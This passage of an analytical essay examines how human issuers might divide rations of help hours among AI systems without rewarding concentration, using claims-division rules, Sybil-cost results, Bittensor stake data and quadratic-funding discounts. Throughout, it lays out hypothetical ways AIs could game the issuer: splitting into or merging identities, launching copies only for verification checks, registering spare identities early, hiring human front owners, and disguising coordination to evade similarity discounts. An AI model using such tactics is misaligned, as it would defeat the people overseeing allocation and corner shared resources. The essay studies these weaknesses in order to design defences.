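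De Frutos contrasts it with a rule that economists derived from the Talmud. When the assets are less than half of the total claims, this rule pays all creditors equally, except that nobody gets more than half their claim. When the assets are more than half, it divides the losses equally, except that nobody loses more than half their claim. Suppose four AIs hold claims to 100, 200, 300 and 400 hours. If humans can supply 400 hours, the AI with the largest claim gets 125, or 175 if it splits its claim evenly between two names. If humans can supply 700 hours, the AIs with the two smallest claims get about 167 between them, or 200 if they merge. An issuer using this rule would have to watch for splitting when hours are scarce and for merging when they are plentiful.

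*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2003) later derived the proportional rule from weaker conditions. It requires only that no pair of claimants can gain by merging and no claimant can gain by splitting in two. There must be at least three potential claimants, the rule must hand out the whole amount, and at least one claimant's award must have an upper or lower limit. The limit replaces the assumption that more work never earns less. Without it, other rules also satisfy the equations, but their payments vary without bound over even the smallest range of claims.

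Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, found that when claims are positive rational numbers, preventing identical claimants from gaining by merging or splitting is enough to require proportional division. Exact copies of an AI system with equal claims would count as identical claimants, so an issuer concerned only about copies would still have to pay in proportion to claims.

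### What a trusted list makes possible

Proportional pay does not prevent concentration. An AI that does 60% of the work gets 60 of the 100 hours and can dictate terms to the others, as a merged model could when it inherited six rations. If all the AIs can turn hours into more work at the same rate, the first AI's share stays at 60%.

The issuer has better options if it knows exactly who the recipients are. Ju and colleagues also studied a fixed list of at least three recipients who can shift claims among themselves but cannot add or remove names. Equal shares are then safe, because shifting a claim changes nobody's share. So is a mixture of equal and proportional shares. With n recipients and a pool of E hours, recipient i gets

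E · (s/n + (1 − s) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ),

where s is the part of the pool that humans divide equally.

At s = 0.5, an AI that did all the work in the group of ten would get 55 hours, which is less than the 60 it needs to corner the supply. An AI that did 60% of the work would get 35. But if that AI added 13 copies of itself to the list, it and its copies would have 14 of the 23 names. Together they would get about 30 hours from the equal half of the pool and 30 from the proportional half, which is just enough to corner the supply.

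A cap has the same weakness. If no name may receive more than 10 hours, an AI that has done enough work to earn 60 hours can still collect them all by splitting the work across six names.

*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version of the problem. It defines a Sybil cost as the extra amount one party pays to run several identities, compared with the total that separate parties would pay to run one each. Requiring a deposit for each identity does not create a Sybil cost, because the total is the same whether one AI owns all the identities or separate AIs own one each. The issuer can charge a single owner more only if it knows that the identities share an owner.

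In Kwon and colleagues' model, a system with a Sybil cost and suitable rewards eventually spreads power evenly. Without that cost, the chance of this is close to zero when the gap between rich and poor is large. In Bitcoin, a participant at the 15th percentile had less than 0.0015% of the richest participant's computing power. Kwon and colleagues knew of no blockchain open to everyone that imposed a Sybil cost without a trusted party to manage real identities. Humans who issue rewards could be that party, but they would then have to identify recipients, which a proportional rule lets them avoid.

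### A network that pays for AI work

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people for running AI models and judging the results. Pay depends on performance scores and stake, the tokens a participant locks up in the network. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed nearly two years of records from 121,567 accounts in 64 sub-networks. In the median sub-network, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards.

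Among accounts that ran models, reward's correlation with stake was generally 0.5 to 0.8, while its correlation with performance score was only 0.1 to 0.3. The performance score measures how much the judges trust a model's output, which may not be the same as its usefulness. An issuer that planned to pay AIs by contribution could have the same problem if existing wealth affected how it measured contribution. The records end in February 2025, just before a major change to how Bittensor values its sub-networks.

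Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another company in blockchain-based AI, propose capping the stake that counts for each account at the 88th percentile. In their test on the historical data, this raised the number of accounts that would have to collude to control a majority, whether they used daily, weekly or monthly records. But a test on past records cannot measure how people would respond to the cap. A large holder could spread its stake over many accounts, making the network look less concentrated than it is.

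### Expiry, caps, checks and delays

An issuer that wants to limit concentration without complete knowledge of its recipients can still use partial measures:

| Measure | What the issuer has to know | How an AI can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of unused hours | When it issued each hour | Turn the hours into something that lasts, such as written advice |
| Cap per owner | Who really controls each AI | Pay other people to pose as owners |
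| Cap per computing budget | How much hardware each AI uses | Buy or briefly rent more hardware |
| Periodic re-verification | Whether each recipient is still running and separate | Start copies for the check |
| Delay for new identities | When each identity began | Register spare identities early |
| Discount for similar behaviour | How alike the recipients are | Make copies act differently |

Expiry requires the issuer to know the least, because it can treat every hour alike, whoever holds it. Suppose an AI gets 10 hours a month and loses a fifth of its unused balance each month. However long it saves, it can never hold more than 50 hours. Lui and Sun propose this kind of charge, called demurrage, for Bittensor rewards. Spreading the balance over several accounts doesn't help, because each part shrinks by a fifth. Spreading would help if the issuer exempted small balances or limited how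 much each account could save, as a karma system might. Expiry also doesn't stop an AI from buying 60 hours every month and using them at once.

A cap per owner requires the issuer to decide what counts as a separate owner. Weyl and colleagues point out that firms can be independent on paper but have the same large shareholders, or directors who are friends. They give the example of a conference panel whose members together ran about 90% of Bitcoin's computing power. Checking that every owner is a different person is not enough either, because an attacker can hire people who have no interest in the system. If each extra ration is worth 18 to an AI, it could pay a front person anything less than 18 per ration and still profit.

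A cap tied to computing power is harder to escape by copying. If humans allow 10 hours a month for every 1,000 processors, 14 copies that share 1,000 processors get 10 hours between them. But this is still a proportional rule, with hardware counted as the contribution, so an AI with 60% of the processors can get 60% of the hours. The issuer would have to know which processors the AI controls to limit its total any further.

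Periodic re-verification has the same weakness as counting recipients on a fixed day, because extra copies only need to run during the check. Some systems for proving that users are human make everyone take part at the same moment so that nobody can appear twice. A similar check on AIs would force a family of 14 to run all its members at once. If the check lasted one hour a month, the 13 extra copies would need 13 hours of running time in total, compared with about 9,500 hours if they had to run all month. Random checks would increase the running time needed, but they could also exclude an honest AI whose operator had paused it.

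A delay does not stop an AI that registers spare identities early, and maintaining the spares may take few resources. If each one uses resources worth half an hour of human help a month, a six-month wait uses 3 hours' worth, which is less than the first ration of 10 hours.

### Discounts for holders who behave alike

Weyl and colleagues suggest treating accounts that act together as partly the same participant. They developed the idea for quadratic funding, in which a community adds public money to private donations. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the added money is proportional to

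(Σ √cᵢ)² − Σ cᵢ.

At full scale, the formula adds $90 when ten people give $1 each, but nothing when one person gives $10. This is meant to reward broad support, but one person with ten accounts can collect the $90 by giving $1 from each. Humans would face the same problem if they added hours to projects that several AIs had supported with their own hours.

If the issuer knows which donors work together, it can treat their combined donation as one. For three donors who give $1 each, the ordinary match is $6. If two of them are colleagues, it falls to

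(√2 + 1)² − 3 ≈ $2.83.

The method needs accurate information about groups. If the issuer mistakes even one colluding group for independent donors, that group can extract an unlimited amount.

A formula that Buterin proposed in 2019 estimates these ties from the donations themselves. Suppose A and B give x_A and x_B to the same project. Their match is

2M · √(x_A · x_B) / (M + S),

where M is a limit that the issuer sets, and S is the sum of √(x_A · x_B) over every project that both support. The more they have in common, the smaller the match for each new joint donation, and no pair can ever collect more than 2M in total.

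With N false identities, the loss is therefore at most M(N² − N). At M = $1, 14 identities can extract at most $182, compared with $18,200 under the ordinary formula if each gave $100 to a fake project. Doubling the identities to 28 raises the limit to $756, so the discount makes false identities less profitable but still leaves a reason to create them.

Weyl and colleagues describe these formulas as first attempts that are bound to have weaknesses. They also ask whether people would avoid acquiring tokens that revealed their ties. AIs could similarly hide their ties. For example, six AIs planning to corner the supply could support different projects for a year to keep their scores near zero, then act together in the month that mattered.

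Researchers have since studied how to make near-duplicates share weight in other settings. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) gives a general way to construct weights in ordinary geometric space that treat items symmetrically, change gradually as items move, and make similar items share weight. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to learning from human preferences, and proves that adding a near-copy of one option changes the result only slightly. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) applies Berriaud's approach to social media posts. In one version, every point in the space has a vote that is divided equally among the posts near it, so copies of a post share the same votes.

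An issuer could compare how AIs behave, give less weight to those that behave alike, and divide the hours by weight. Fourteen identical copies would then get little more than one AI. However, the issuer would have to rely on its measure of similarity instead of its count of recipients, and an AI could evade that measure by training its copies to write in different styles and take on different parts of the same plan. The discount could also penalise honest AIs. If developers had fine-tuned ten such AIs from one base model, they might behave alike without any agreement, and the weights would shift hours from them to any newcomer that behaved differently.
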